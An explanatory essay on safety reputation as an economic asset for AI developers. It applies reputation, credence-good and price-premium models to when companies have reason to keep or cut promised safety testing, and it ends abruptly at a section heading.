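# Safety reputation as an asset AI companies can build up or spend

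## What a reputation for safety is, and who acts on it

A company's safety reputation is what outsiders believe about how carefully it behaves, based on its record and what others say about it. Economists have studied reputation since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary goods, and have often asked when a seller with a good reputation has reason to keep deserving it. The same question now applies to AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several of them present themselves as careful and ask customers, staff and governments to rely on that.

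Outsiders can use a finished model and read what its maker publishes, but they cannot watch the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that the details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems are still mostly hidden from users, insurers, investors and policymakers. So people rely on the maker's reputation. This is sensible, but if customers pay for care that they cannot see, the company can cut back on it and keep charging for it until somebody finds out.

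A company builds a reputation by giving something up now so that people will rightly expect better conduct from it later. It spends that reputation when it delivers less than people believe they are getting and gains from the difference until they notice. The asset it builds or spends is its reputational capital, the future income and goodwill it can expect because of its reputation. Part of this capital is a premium, the extra profit the company earns each year because people trust it. Other parts are not monetary, such as a regulator's willingness to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

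### Hidden skill and hidden action

*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the economic literature, defines reputation as what buyers know and believe about a seller's skill and behaviour. A new diner can't know whether a chef is skilled, a problem economists call hidden information. A skilled chef may also buy cheap ingredients when nobody is looking. This is hidden action, a choice that affects what the buyer gets but that the buyer cannot observe.

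Customers of an AI developer do not know whether its researchers are able to make a model safe. They also do not know whether management gave those researchers the six weeks of testing they wanted or only two. A company spends its reputation mostly through hidden action, by reducing effort that customers cannot see, because it can change its effort within weeks but its skill only slowly.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives a simple formal version of how buyers learn. Let $\mu$ be the probability that buyers assign to a seller's being good. A good seller's products work with probability $\alpha_H$, a bad seller's with the lower probability $\alpha_L$. A buyer who values a working product at 1 and a broken one at 0 will pay

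$$p = \mu\,\alpha_H + (1-\mu)\,\alpha_L$$

and will revise $\mu$ by Bayes' rule after every sale. In this model $\mu$ simply is the reputation.

Suppose buyers start out thinking a seller is as likely to be good as bad ($\mu = 0.5$), and that good sellers' products work 99% of the time and bad sellers' 90%. Ten working products in a row raise $\mu$ to about 0.72. For a rarer kind of failure, which a careful maker avoids in 99.9% of releases and a careless maker in 99%, ten clean releases raise $\mu$ from 0.5 to only about 0.52, whereas a failure on the first release would lower it to about 0.09. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of care when accidents are rare even for careless makers, and anyone judging rare dangers has to look at other evidence too.

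### Safety, belief, ratings and popularity

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers who apply these models to ask "reputation for what". With AI developers, people can easily confuse four things. Actual safety is how unlikely a company's AI models and conduct are to cause harm. The company's reputation for safety is what other people believe about its actual safety. A published rating is a score or grade from an outside body. General liking for a brand covers everything else people enjoy about a product, including its price and tone of voice.

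A developer's safety rating, its popularity and people's beliefs about its safety can each change without the others. A developer might improve its rating by publishing an existing document, without changing any model. Its popularity might fall because users find the new version cold. Even a perfectly accurate rating can leave most people's beliefs unchanged. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model a market with two firms in which certification is always truthful but only a fraction $\lambda$ of users can interpret it. If a user gains $v$ from the more reliable model's reliability and loses $\ell$ from its slower speed, its true advantage before price is $v - \ell$, but buyers perceive an average advantage of only $\lambda v - \ell$. For some values of the fixed cost of building a reliable system, both firms then sell the less reliable model, even though society would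 be better off if one of them sold the more reliable one.

Word of mouth is also flawed. Arbel (2024), a legal scholar, argues that participation, selection and social desirability biases systematically distort the information behind reputations, and that reputation is much less reliable than people have traditionally assumed. Whether a company is spending its reputation depends on the gap between how safe people believe it is and how safe it actually is. A change in ratings or popularity is at best indirect evidence about that gap.

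### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect a search good, such as a chair, before paying, but has to use an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, to judge it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third class, credence goods, where the seller is an expert who knows better than the customer what the customer needs (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). Customers often cannot verify the quality of a credence good even after consuming it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

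In the standard example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Sellers do seem to take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations.

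AI safety can fall into different classes of good, depending on the harm. Everyday reliability is fairly close to an experience good. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that anyone can look up benchmarks of how often a model makes things up, and that public reviewers document faults in the code it writes. Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful, even about everyday reliability. A fluent answer may contain invented citations, and a program may fail only in unusual cases, so some users never trace the error or trace it too late.

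Protection against rare and severe harm, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack, is a strong form of credence good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares it to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot directly evaluate. A car owner can at least see whether the car runs, but the buyer of an AI model cannot tell whether a year without disaster means the model is safe or its maker was lucky.

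Markets for credence goods can still work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts deal honestly if a few conditions hold. One is that either the customer can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable for inadequate treatment. They found that every earlier model in the literature had assumed one or the other. Neither is reliable for catastrophic AI risks, because outsiders mostly lack the access to verify what a developer did, and a liable company can pay only as much as it has.

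### Names and the people behind them

If people cannot inspect the care itself, they have to attach their trust to something they can recognise, usually a name. The software developer Martin Sustrik's essay *On the Nature of Reputation* starts from trademark law. Anyone can invent brand names for free, but getting people to trust one is expensive because it takes good products or a lot of advertising. The owner cannot easily transfer that trust to a different name, because it exists in other people's minds. Lawyers use "goodwill" for the part of a company's value that comes from owning a trademark, which is close to reputational capital.

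Sustrik's test case is MySQL, a database program. Its creators sold it to Sun Microsystems, which Oracle then bought, and the engineers took a copy of the code and continued working on it under the name MariaDB. Because the people no longer worked under the original name, one could ask which of the two users had trusted. Sustrik's impression is that the trust mostly stayed with MySQL, though he says that data are hard to get. He also says that users stayed because they had never thought about switching, which weakens the example somewhat, since that is inertia as much as trust. The difference may not matter much to a company wondering what it can get away with. An AI developer can likewise keep its reputation for safety after losing the researchers who made it careful.

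*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) turned the idea into a formal model. In the model, a firm's only asset is its name, and names can change owners without customers seeing it. Firms then buy and sell names in equilibrium, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. The intuition is that if customers took a good name as proof of a good owner, bad owners could also make money from it and would bid for it. In a later version, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

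Trade in company names can survive even when customers can see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) and Deb's *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (2012) both find equilibria in which customers see a name change hands and still trust it. Deb's result is more reassuring because competent firms can set themselves apart from the rest in those equilibria.

A seller might also abandon its name. In Cabral's model, if new names cost nothing, the seller does best by cheating, disappearing and returning under another name. Buyers who foresee this refuse to pay for quality. Trust survives only if starting again costs more than $e/\delta$, where $e$ is the cost of making a good product and $\delta$ is the weight the seller puts on next period's income. For leading AI developers, starting again would cost far more than that. Trout puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 at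 over $5 billion, and a newcomer would need to spend roughly that much before anyone compared its models with the leaders'.

A developer can easily change what its name stands for. Sustrik recalls reading about a regional government in Africa that preferred customary law to written law, because the central government could alter the written law whenever it liked. People trusted the label "the law", whatever the current wording. A company's own safety rules are in much the same position, because the company can rewrite them and many of the people they reassure have probably not read the latest version.

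### What goes into an AI developer's safety reputation

Those rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a document describing how a developer will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if required safeguards are not ready.

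A system card is a developer's published report on how a particular model behaves, how it was tested and what risks the tests revealed. Readers can compare this account of what the developer did with what it promised in its framework. But the developer writes both documents, and Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of published test results often cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

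Outside testing partly addresses this. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But developers negotiate the contracts for this access individually, the public rarely sees the terms, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, and say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

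A company's structure adds to its reputation for safety when it appears to put someone other than shareholders in charge, for example by giving a non-profit board the power to dismiss the chief executive. Public statements also add to it, including executives' warnings about their own technology. Trout cites a 2023 warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Such a warning can persuade people that the speaker takes the danger seriously, but it is easy to make and doesn't commit the company to anything.

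A careless company can also produce most of this material. Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection, in which responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims for less money. The Digital Trust Council's *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes the same problem for buyers. It says that responsible work inside organisations produces no signal that outsiders can independently verify, and that buyers cannot tell trustworthy systems from imitations.

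### Who acts on it

Business customers probably have the most direct influence. They can sign or refuse contracts, pay more or less, and demand an audit before they buy. They also have a selfish reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on a developer's AI and bear safety-related costs themselves. These firms want safer AI, so the developer can charge them higher fees for it. In this model, competition among the firms generally raises investment in safety. But business customers can lack the information they need to judge safety. Trout finds them in a harder position than consumers, because the consequences of using an AI system across a whole company can be difficult to foresee.

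Consumers can give or withhold subscriptions and attention. One cancellation doesn't matter to a large developer, but many at once would. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers who can't tell how risky a model is can't adjust what they are willing to pay for it. Consumers are therefore likely to react more to incidents and headlines than to testing practice.

Staff can choose to stay or work elsewhere, and they see things that nobody outside the company does. Leaving for a rival is easy in California, where much of the workforce is, because non-compete clauses are void there. Trout's example of this power is the threat by more than 700 OpenAI employees to quit in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The threat shows how much leverage staff have, but it is no evidence that they will use it for safety, because the employees were demanding Altman's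 return and the board's resignation.

Companies that spend more than they earn rely heavily on investors, who can attach conditions to their capital or price in the risk of a disaster. But investors may equally reward speed. Insurers can offer or refuse cover, and some already exclude harms from AI altogether.

Regulators can impose or withhold rules and penalties, and governments are also large buyers. A developer with a good reputation may hope for lighter rules and a chance to be heard when officials draft new ones. Rivals can respond to a company's caution by being cautious too or by racing ahead. Askell and colleagues list high trust between developers among the conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, so a company known to cut corners gives the others less reason to be careful. Rivals also share a reputation to some extent, since a serious accident at one company would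 damage the standing of the whole industry. Trout argues that a careless firm can therefore benefit from its competitors' higher standards.

Safety researchers outside the company have little money to offer or withhold, but they can publicly endorse it, take part in testing, recommend it to students or warn them off, and publish criticism. They influence the company mainly through the other audiences, few of whom can read a system card critically without help.

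Some of the people with most at stake in a company's safety are not its customers, staff or investors, so they have no purchases, labour or investment to withhold. Harm to them is called third-party harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Pedestrians cannot punish a carmaker by refusing to buy a car that someone else is driving, so they have to depend on courts and regulators to make the company bear the cost of harming them.

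## When keeping a reputation pays more than cutting quality

Customers, unlike bystanders, can punish a seller who cheats by no longer buying. Economists had long thought of this threat as a private substitute for the courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat keeps a seller honest only if its price is above its costs, because otherwise it loses nothing when customers leave.

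### Why honesty needs a price above cost

Klein and Leffler deliberately assume a harsh market, in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about money, not honesty. Before paying, buyers can check that a product meets some low minimum quality, but not whether it is any better than that. However, buyers tell each other everything, so if a seller cheats one of them, they all know by the next period and never again trust it with a purchase they cannot check.

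Suppose competition has pushed the price of the good product down to what it costs to make, including a normal return on the money invested. An honest seller then never earns more than that return. A seller that secretly switches to the minimum product, which is cheaper to make, keeps the difference for one period and then loses its customers. Since it was making no extra profit on those customers, it is better off cheating. Buyers can work this out in advance and refuse to pay for more than the minimum, so nobody makes the good product, although people want it and would pay what it costs.

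If the price is higher than that, an honest seller earns the extra on every sale for as long as it stays in business. A cheat earns it only once, though on more units, because its lower costs make it worth selling more. If the price is high enough, the honest seller's continuing income is worth more than the cheat's one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what a seller promised them. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because people had to trust them with precious metals.

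Sometimes no price is high enough to keep a seller honest, because a cheat could expand its sales too far before buyers caught on. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at a real interest rate of 5%, the mechanism works as long as a cheat would not increase its output by more than 20 times, which is a loose requirement for most goods. It fails for goods that cost almost nothing to produce in bulk, and their example is money. A private issuer of banknotes could print a vast number before anyone noticed, so no premium would keep it honest, and in most places the government issues the money.

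A seller also has less to lose if it could recover its investment by closing down. Money spent on a logo, a shop sign or an advertising campaign is lost if the customers leave, so Klein and Leffler liken it to collateral. They use this to explain advertisements that contain no information about the product. An obviously expensive campaign shows buyers that the company expects to earn the money back over many years, which it can do only by keeping its customers. Assets with a good resale value reassure buyers much less. By this reasoning, a data centre that other companies would gladly rent is poor collateral, however much it cost.

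Klein and Leffler offer little evidence for their theory. Unbranded aspirin had 7% of the ordinary aspirin market in the United States but only 1% of the children's aspirin market. They take this to mean that people pay more for assurance when poor quality would do more harm. That fits the theory, but parents may just be more nervous when they buy for their children, and we can't tell from the figures whether the branded makers were more careful.

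### Building a reputation and milking it

A new seller also has to earn customers' trust. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) treats reputation as an asset that a firm pays to build. A newcomer has no record, so buyers will pay it only the price of a minimum-quality product. If it makes a good product, it loses money at first. Once buyers have seen the quality, they pay more, and the premium gradually repays the early loss.

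The working paper behind that article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains a short derivation of how large the premium must be. Let $c$ be the cost of making the good product, $c_0$ the cost of making the minimum product, and $p$ the price that a trusted firm can charge. Let $r$ be the discount rate, which measures how much less the firm values money that arrives a period later. A firm can "milk" its reputation by selling the minimum product at the trusted price once and then leaving the market, which earns it $p - c_0$. If it keeps up its quality instead, it earns $p - c$ now and in every later period, which is worth $\frac{1+r}{r}(p - c)$ today. Milking does not pay if

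$$\frac{1+r}{r}\,(p - c) \;\ge\; p - c_0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p \;\ge\; c + r\,(c - c_0).$$

Free entry also puts an upper limit on the price. Above $c + r(c - c_0)$, newcomers could more than recover their early losses, so they would keep entering. The price therefore settles at exactly $c + r(c - c_0)$, which includes a premium of $r(c - c_0)$.

Suppose the good product costs 100 to make, the minimum product costs 60, and $r$ is 0.1. The premium is then 4 and the price 104. A firm that cuts quality to the minimum while still charging 104 earns 44 once. A firm that keeps up its quality earns 4 now and 4 in every later year, which is also worth 44 today. A newcomer loses 40 in its first year because it sells for 60 a product that costs 100 to make, and the 4 a year it earns afterwards is worth 40. An established firm will therefore look profitable every year even though it has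 only broken even over its whole life. Shapiro warned that people can misjudge a firm's market power from its profits if they leave its reputation out of its assets.

The firm needs a larger premium if buyers are slow to learn. If they take several periods to discover the true quality, the premium must be roughly that many times larger. If they discover it only with some probability each period, Shapiro's formula divides $r$ by that probability. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the premium in the example would have to rise from 4 to 20. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after the purchase. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concludes more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

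A government can reduce the premium by raising the legal minimum. If the worst legal product costs 80 to make, a cheat saves 20 instead of 40, and the premium falls from 4 to 2. People who buy the good product then pay less for the same thing. The standard hurts people who wanted the cheap product it bans. It also hurts firms that already have a good reputation, because the value of that reputation falls from 44 to 22 in the example. Shapiro found that the best standard is strict enough to exclude some products that some people would like to buy. *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez, 2011) also finds that simple regulation can strengthen the incentive that reputation provides, in a market where firms come and go and buyers cannot see what firms invest in quality.

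In Shapiro's model nobody cheats, and the result about minimum standards depends partly on that. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, add random jumps in costs, which push some trusted firms into cheating. In their numerical example, 44% of the firms with a reputation for high quality cheat when there is no standard. A standard set at 70% of the high-quality level raises trusted firms' price from $4.33 to $4.45, because those that cheat must then make a better product, which costs more. Trusted firms' customers still get more for their money, since the average quality they receive rises from 0.56 to 0.88, where 1 is high quality. When the cost jumps are small enough, nobody cheats and Shapiro's result holds. Panzar and Savage make no claim about how often the price would rise in practice.

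### The no-cheating condition

Shapiro's basic inequality compares what a firm saves by a lapse with what its reputation will earn it later. It takes for granted that buyers always find out and that the whole premium then disappears. Neither is certain for a company whose work outsiders cannot watch. Consider an AI developer that has promised a month of safety tests before each release and is thinking of skipping them. Its decision depends on five quantities:

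- $s$ is the one-time gain from the lapse, such as the cost of the tests and the income from releasing a month earlier.
- $q$ is the chance that outsiders discover the lapse.
- $L$ is the share of the premium that the company loses if they do, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
- $\pi$ is the company's yearly premium.
- $r$ is the company's yearly discount rate. At $r = 0.1$, it regards 110 next year as worth 100 now.

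The gain comes once and the loss goes on for ever, so the company has to convert the loss into a single sum. Someone with 500 in an account that pays 10% interest can withdraw 50 every year without ever touching the 500. An income of 50 a year for ever is therefore worth 500 today. In general, if the first payment is a year away,

$$\frac{\pi}{1+r} + \frac{\pi}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{\pi}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{\pi}{r}.$$

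Assuming "for ever" adds less to the total than it seems to, because distant years are heavily discounted. At a discount rate of 10%, the first ten years account for about 307 of the 500.

If the company keeps its promise, its future premium is worth $\pi/r$. If it skips the tests, it gains $s$ at once, but with probability $q$ it loses a share $L$ of that future premium. On average it then has

$$s + \frac{\pi}{r} - q\,L\,\frac{\pi}{r}.$$

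Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when

$$s \;\le\; \frac{q\,L\,\pi}{r}.$$

This is the no-cheating condition. It reduces to Shapiro's formula for the premium when $q = 1$, $L = 1$ and $s = c - c_0$.

Suppose the developer would gain $100 million by skipping the tests, earns a premium of $50 million a year and has a discount rate of 10%. If discovery is certain and would destroy the whole premium, skipping the tests would cost the developer $500 million (50 / 0.1), five times what it would gain.

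Now suppose outsiders have only a one-in-five chance of finding out, and the company would keep half its premium if they did, perhaps because many customers don't follow such news. The expected cost is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 500 = 50$, so the company does better by cheating. Neither the low chance of discovery nor the partial loss would make cheating pay on its own. With $q = 0.2$ and a total loss, the expected cost is 100, which leaves the company indifferent. With certain discovery and half the premium lost, it is 250, so the company does better by not cheating.

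Impatience can have the same effect as secrecy, even if customers are just as watchful. If discovery is certain and the loss is total, as before, but $r$ rises to 0.5, the future premium is worth only $50/0.5 = 100$ and the company is again indifferent. At that rate it values all its future trust at two years' worth of premium, and more than half of that value comes from the next two years. A company might discount this steeply if it were short of cash or thought that a race with its rivals would soon be over.

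Solving the condition for the premium gives $\pi \ge rs/(qL)$. In the example with a one-in-five chance of discovery and half the premium at risk, the premium would have to double to 100 a year. Doubling the chance of discovery to 40% would also meet the condition, without raising the premium. A modest premium can therefore give a company reason to behave well if outsiders are good at checking, but the worse they are at it, the larger the premium has to be.

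None of the five quantities is fixed. In *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, Fedele and Tedeschi (2014) assume that the chance of discovery grows with the share of customers a firm cheats and with its market share, reasoning that people watch large firms more closely. In their model, a larger firm can therefore credibly promise higher quality. But a trusted company may also have more to gain from a lapse, so $s$ can rise along with $\pi$. The loss is smaller than $L\pi/r$ if buyers forgive after a few years, and larger if the company would forfeit some further sum on discovery.

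The condition can also hold before a scandal and fail after it. If the developer in the example is caught once and loses 90% of its premium, the remaining 5 a year is worth 50 at a discount rate of 0.1. Another lapse worth 100 would then pay even if it were certain to be discovered.

This reasoning concerns only self-interest. Managers who care about safety may refuse to compromise it even when doing so would be profitable, while others may compromise it unprofitably because they underestimate the chance of discovery.

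### What the argument takes for granted

Keeping a reputation pays more than cutting quality only if the company expects to be in business for a long time, or at least doesn't know when it will stop. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows the date of the last sale, the seller will cheat on that sale, because there is no later business to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, and no price premium can prevent the cheating. A premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day.

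A risk of closing makes the premium less valuable. In the example, a one-in-ten chance each year that the company will not survive into the next would cut the value of its future premium from 500 to 225. Growth makes the premium more valuable, and Klein and Leffler note that firms with growing demand can make do with smaller premiums. If the developer's premium grew by 5% a year, its value today would rise from 500 to 1,000. It is hard to say which effect is stronger for a young company in a fast-growing industry where many firms may fail.

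Buyers must also share what they learn. In Klein and Leffler's model, they do this perfectly and never forget. If new customers keep arriving who haven't heard about past lapses, or if old customers forget them, a cheat can keep selling longer and honest sellers need a larger premium. Frequent purchases help because buyers discover the cheating sooner. A wide range of products also helps if customers disappointed by one product buy less of all the others.

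Buyers also need to know something about the seller's costs. A price of 104 reassures them only if they know that honest production costs 100, since a wasteful firm could charge 104 and earn no premium. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?*, model buyers who lack this knowledge. There, firms that can make high quality cheaply prove it by conspicuous spending up front, on a scale that would be unprofitable for less efficient firms. Few customers of an AI developer could estimate what careful testing costs, let alone how much of the price is a reward for doing it.

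### Stiglitz's two objections

Finally, the premium has to survive competition, and the threat to leave has to be believable. Joseph Stiglitz's *Imperfect information in the product market* (1989) questioned both conditions, and Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) describes the two problems before offering a solution.

#### Why would buyers leave for good?

Klein and Leffler simply assume that buyers abandon a company that cheats. But even careful companies sometimes make a bad product, so a customer who has been happy for ten years may reasonably blame one disappointment on bad luck. If leaving would be foolish, the company has little reason to fear losing her.

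Hörner argues that a customer's response to a failure depends on where else she can go. If she has many rivals to choose from, she may leave a supplier that is probably still good because the others look better. In the simplest version of his model, every firm still trading has a spotless record, so a single failure puts a firm behind all its competitors and all its customers leave at once. This gives firms a strong reason to take care, but it also drives out careful firms that are unlucky. If careful firms had a 95% chance of success in each period, about 40% of them would be out of business after ten periods. Hörner's fuller model also has equilibria in which disappointed customers stay in return for a lower price.

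In Fedele and Tedeschi's account, by contrast, each customer leaves because she expects the others to leave. A firm with few customers attracts less scrutiny, so it has less reason to keep up its quality. This reasoning is consistent, but it relies on buyers expecting each other to leave, and they might instead expect everyone to stay. Hörner's argument is stronger because each buyer has a reason of her own to leave, although it requires rivals worth switching to. In a market with three or four sellers that have all had lapses, a disappointed customer might well stay.

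#### Why doesn't competition remove the premium?

A price premium should attract rivals who offer the same product for slightly less. If they undercut each other until the premium is gone, sellers lose the reason it gave them to be honest.

The usual reply is that buyers would treat the lower price as a warning. The product costs 100 to make well and 60 to make badly. If a rival sells it for 102 instead of 104, it earns 2 a year by staying honest, so its future premium is worth 20, but making the product badly would save it 40 immediately. Buyers who know these figures expect the rival to cheat, so they don't buy from it. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds equilibria in which no firm cuts its price because buyers would see that low quality had become more profitable and would stop buying.

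Fedele and Tedeschi describe how a newcomer could get around this. It sells a lower quality at a low price for a short time and commits to a later price high enough to preserve its premium. Buyers get a better deal at first and still have good reason to trust the newcomer later. If such offers work, competition can erode the premium. In Fedele and Tedeschi's equilibrium, these offers fail because buyers reject every offer except the standard one. So a premium can survive competition, but only if buyers are very suspicious of bargains and understand the seller's incentives well. Some earlier theorists instead had to assume that changing suppliers was expensive or that sellers colluded.

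Shapiro gives another reason why competition does not eliminate the premium that reputable firms earn. The yearly premium only repays what a firm lost while building its reputation, so a newcomer has nothing to gain by entering. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that the premium repays money spent on brand names. Rasmusen and Perri object that Klein and Leffler's model does not explain why firms would spend that money. They argue that in the model, a few firms that buyers happen to trust can earn a premium indefinitely, while an equally capable newcomer finds no customers even at a lower price.

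The same market can also end up with no trust. Rasmusen and Perri describe an outcome in which buyers expect poor quality from every firm. Any firm that entered would then deliver poor quality, since it could never earn a premium for anything better. Their model does not explain why buyers come to expect good quality or poor. The theory therefore cannot establish that trusted companies in a given industry earn a premium, which has to be measured.

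## Why a stronger reputation can raise the temptation to exploit it

A company with a strong safety reputation loses more if outsiders catch it cheating, but their trust can also increase what it gains by cheating. An accountant who manages a client's life savings could steal far more than one who only sorts the receipts. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model both effects in *Tempting the Agent* and work out when the second is stronger.

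### How trust increases what a cheat can take

Gatta and colleagues built their model for autonomous software agents that do paid work online and handle other people's money. Whoever controls such an agent can abandon it after a theft and start another under a new name.

The agent's reputation has two parts, both measured from 0 to 1. The level, $F$, is how well customers rate the agent on average. The depth, $M$, is how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting most. An agent with perfect marks from three customers has a high $F$ and a low $M$. $F$ and $M$ together determine $v(F, M)$, which is how much business customers entrust to the agent in each period. A better rating brings in more business, especially if a lot of evidence supports it.

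In each period the agent either serves its customers honestly or cheats them. If it is honest, it earns a fee of $f$ on each unit of business. If it cheats, it takes a larger share, $\theta$, of what customers have entrusted to it. It then pays a fixed cost, $\kappa$, to get back into business, and starts again from a worse position. Leave aside what the agent spends on good service, and assume that it has posted no deposit that it could forfeit. In the current period, cheating then earns it

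$$(\theta v - \kappa) - f v = (\theta - f)\,v - \kappa$$

more than honesty does.

Suppose $\theta = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 10$. An agent with 20 units of business would earn a fee of 2 by being honest. By cheating, it would take 10 but spend all of it getting back into business, leaving it 2 worse off than if it had been honest. With 100 units, it would earn a fee of 10 by being honest, but by cheating it could take 50 and keep 40, which is 30 more. Cheating is more profitable in that period whenever the agent has more than 25 units of business.

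This comparison leaves out the future income that a cheat gives up, which also grows with reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore define temptation as the value of cheating now minus the value of staying honest now, counting all later periods. Let $\beta$ be the weight that the agent puts on next period's income, so that at $\beta = 0.9$ it regards 100 next period as worth 90 today. If reputations change only very slowly, the result is simple. On each unit of business, an honest agent collects $f$ in every period, which is worth $f/(1-\beta)$ in total, while a cheat collects $\theta$ once. Temptation therefore rises with reputation if

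$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

and falls with reputation if $\theta$ is smaller than that.

At $\beta = 0.9$, a fee of 0.1 in every period is worth 1, twice the 0.5 the agent can take by cheating. At $\beta = 0.7$, the fees are worth only 0.33, less than it can take by cheating. The table shows the agent's total gain from cheating in both cases, assuming it gets almost no business after restarting.

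| Business entrusted to the agent | This period only | All periods, $\beta = 0.9$ | All periods, $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | −20 | −6.7 |
| 100 | +30 | −60 | +6.7 |

The patient agent has more reason to be honest as its reputation grows. The impatient agent is honest while it is small and cheats once it has more than 60 units of business, so customers who judged it by its record would trust it most just before it cheated them.

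The condition determines whether temptation rises or falls with reputation, but not whether the agent ever cheats. If getting back into business cost 20 instead of 10, the impatient agent would still be honest with 100 units, even though its temptation would be rising.

### What survives for a company that keeps its name

Unlike these agents, an AI developer cannot easily disappear and return under another name, and it mostly doesn't hold its customers' money. It can instead take the one-time gain from a lapse, which is $s$ in the no-cheating condition. Part of that gain grows with trust, because releasing a model a month early is worth more to a company with more customers waiting for it. Other parts, such as the savings on testers' salaries, may hardly grow.

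A company that cheats loses $qL\pi/r$ on average, so a stronger reputation makes cheating more attractive only if the gain from cheating, $s$, grows faster than this expected loss. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping its tests, with a one-in-five chance of losing a future premium worth $500 million. Its expected loss is also $100 million, so it is indifferent. If a better reputation doubled both the gain and the premium, it would still be indifferent. But if regulators and customers also checked a trusted company less, so that the chance of discovery fell from 20% to 15%, the expected loss would be $150 million and the gain $200 million, and the company would do better by cheating.

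Fedele and Tedeschi assume the opposite, that people watch large firms more closely. Both can be true of a leading AI developer, because its size attracts scrutiny while its good name makes people less suspicious.

A permanent name also gives a company reason to behave well only if its customers hold a lapse against that name. Gatta and colleagues compare a cheat that must start again from nothing with one that carries on under its old name with a lower rating. If the old name is still worth more than a new one, the second cheat can expect more future business, so cheating is more attractive. In the formula they use for their numerical results, business is the square root of the product of the rating and the depth of the record. An agent whose rating falls by a tenth after a lapse, with the depth of its record unchanged, therefore loses only about 5% of its business. An agent with both at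 0.9 would lose about 99% if it had to restart with both at 0.01.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how risky debts are, also have names they would not want to abandon. After the subprime crisis, critics accused them of deliberately overrating some complex securities. The agencies replied that this would have been too dangerous for their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence in a formal model and found that it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from business other than rating complex securities. If rating them is a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax whatever its reputation, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

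Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating had risen over the previous eight years. Their model predicts this trend, but stronger competition for clients among the agencies might also explain it. If the model is right, a developer that sells little besides its most advanced models has less reason to avoid exploiting its reputation than one with other businesses that depend on the same trust. This difference depends on customers connecting those businesses, and someone who hears that a company skipped safety tests on an AI model may go on using its search engine.

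### Resting on past success

A company can also spend its reputation slowly, by investing less and relying on what it achieved earlier. Gatta and colleagues find a mild form of this even among agents that never cheat. These agents put in less effort as their ratings improve, because each further improvement brings in less new business, but more effort as their records get longer, because a good rating then brings in more business.

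*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm that has to keep investing to keep its product good. Buyers can't see the investment or the quality, and the firm's reputation is the probability they assign to the quality being high. Quality lasts until it becomes obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines whether the replacement is good. How the firm's reputation affects its incentive to invest depends on the kind of news buyers learn from.

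#### Good news

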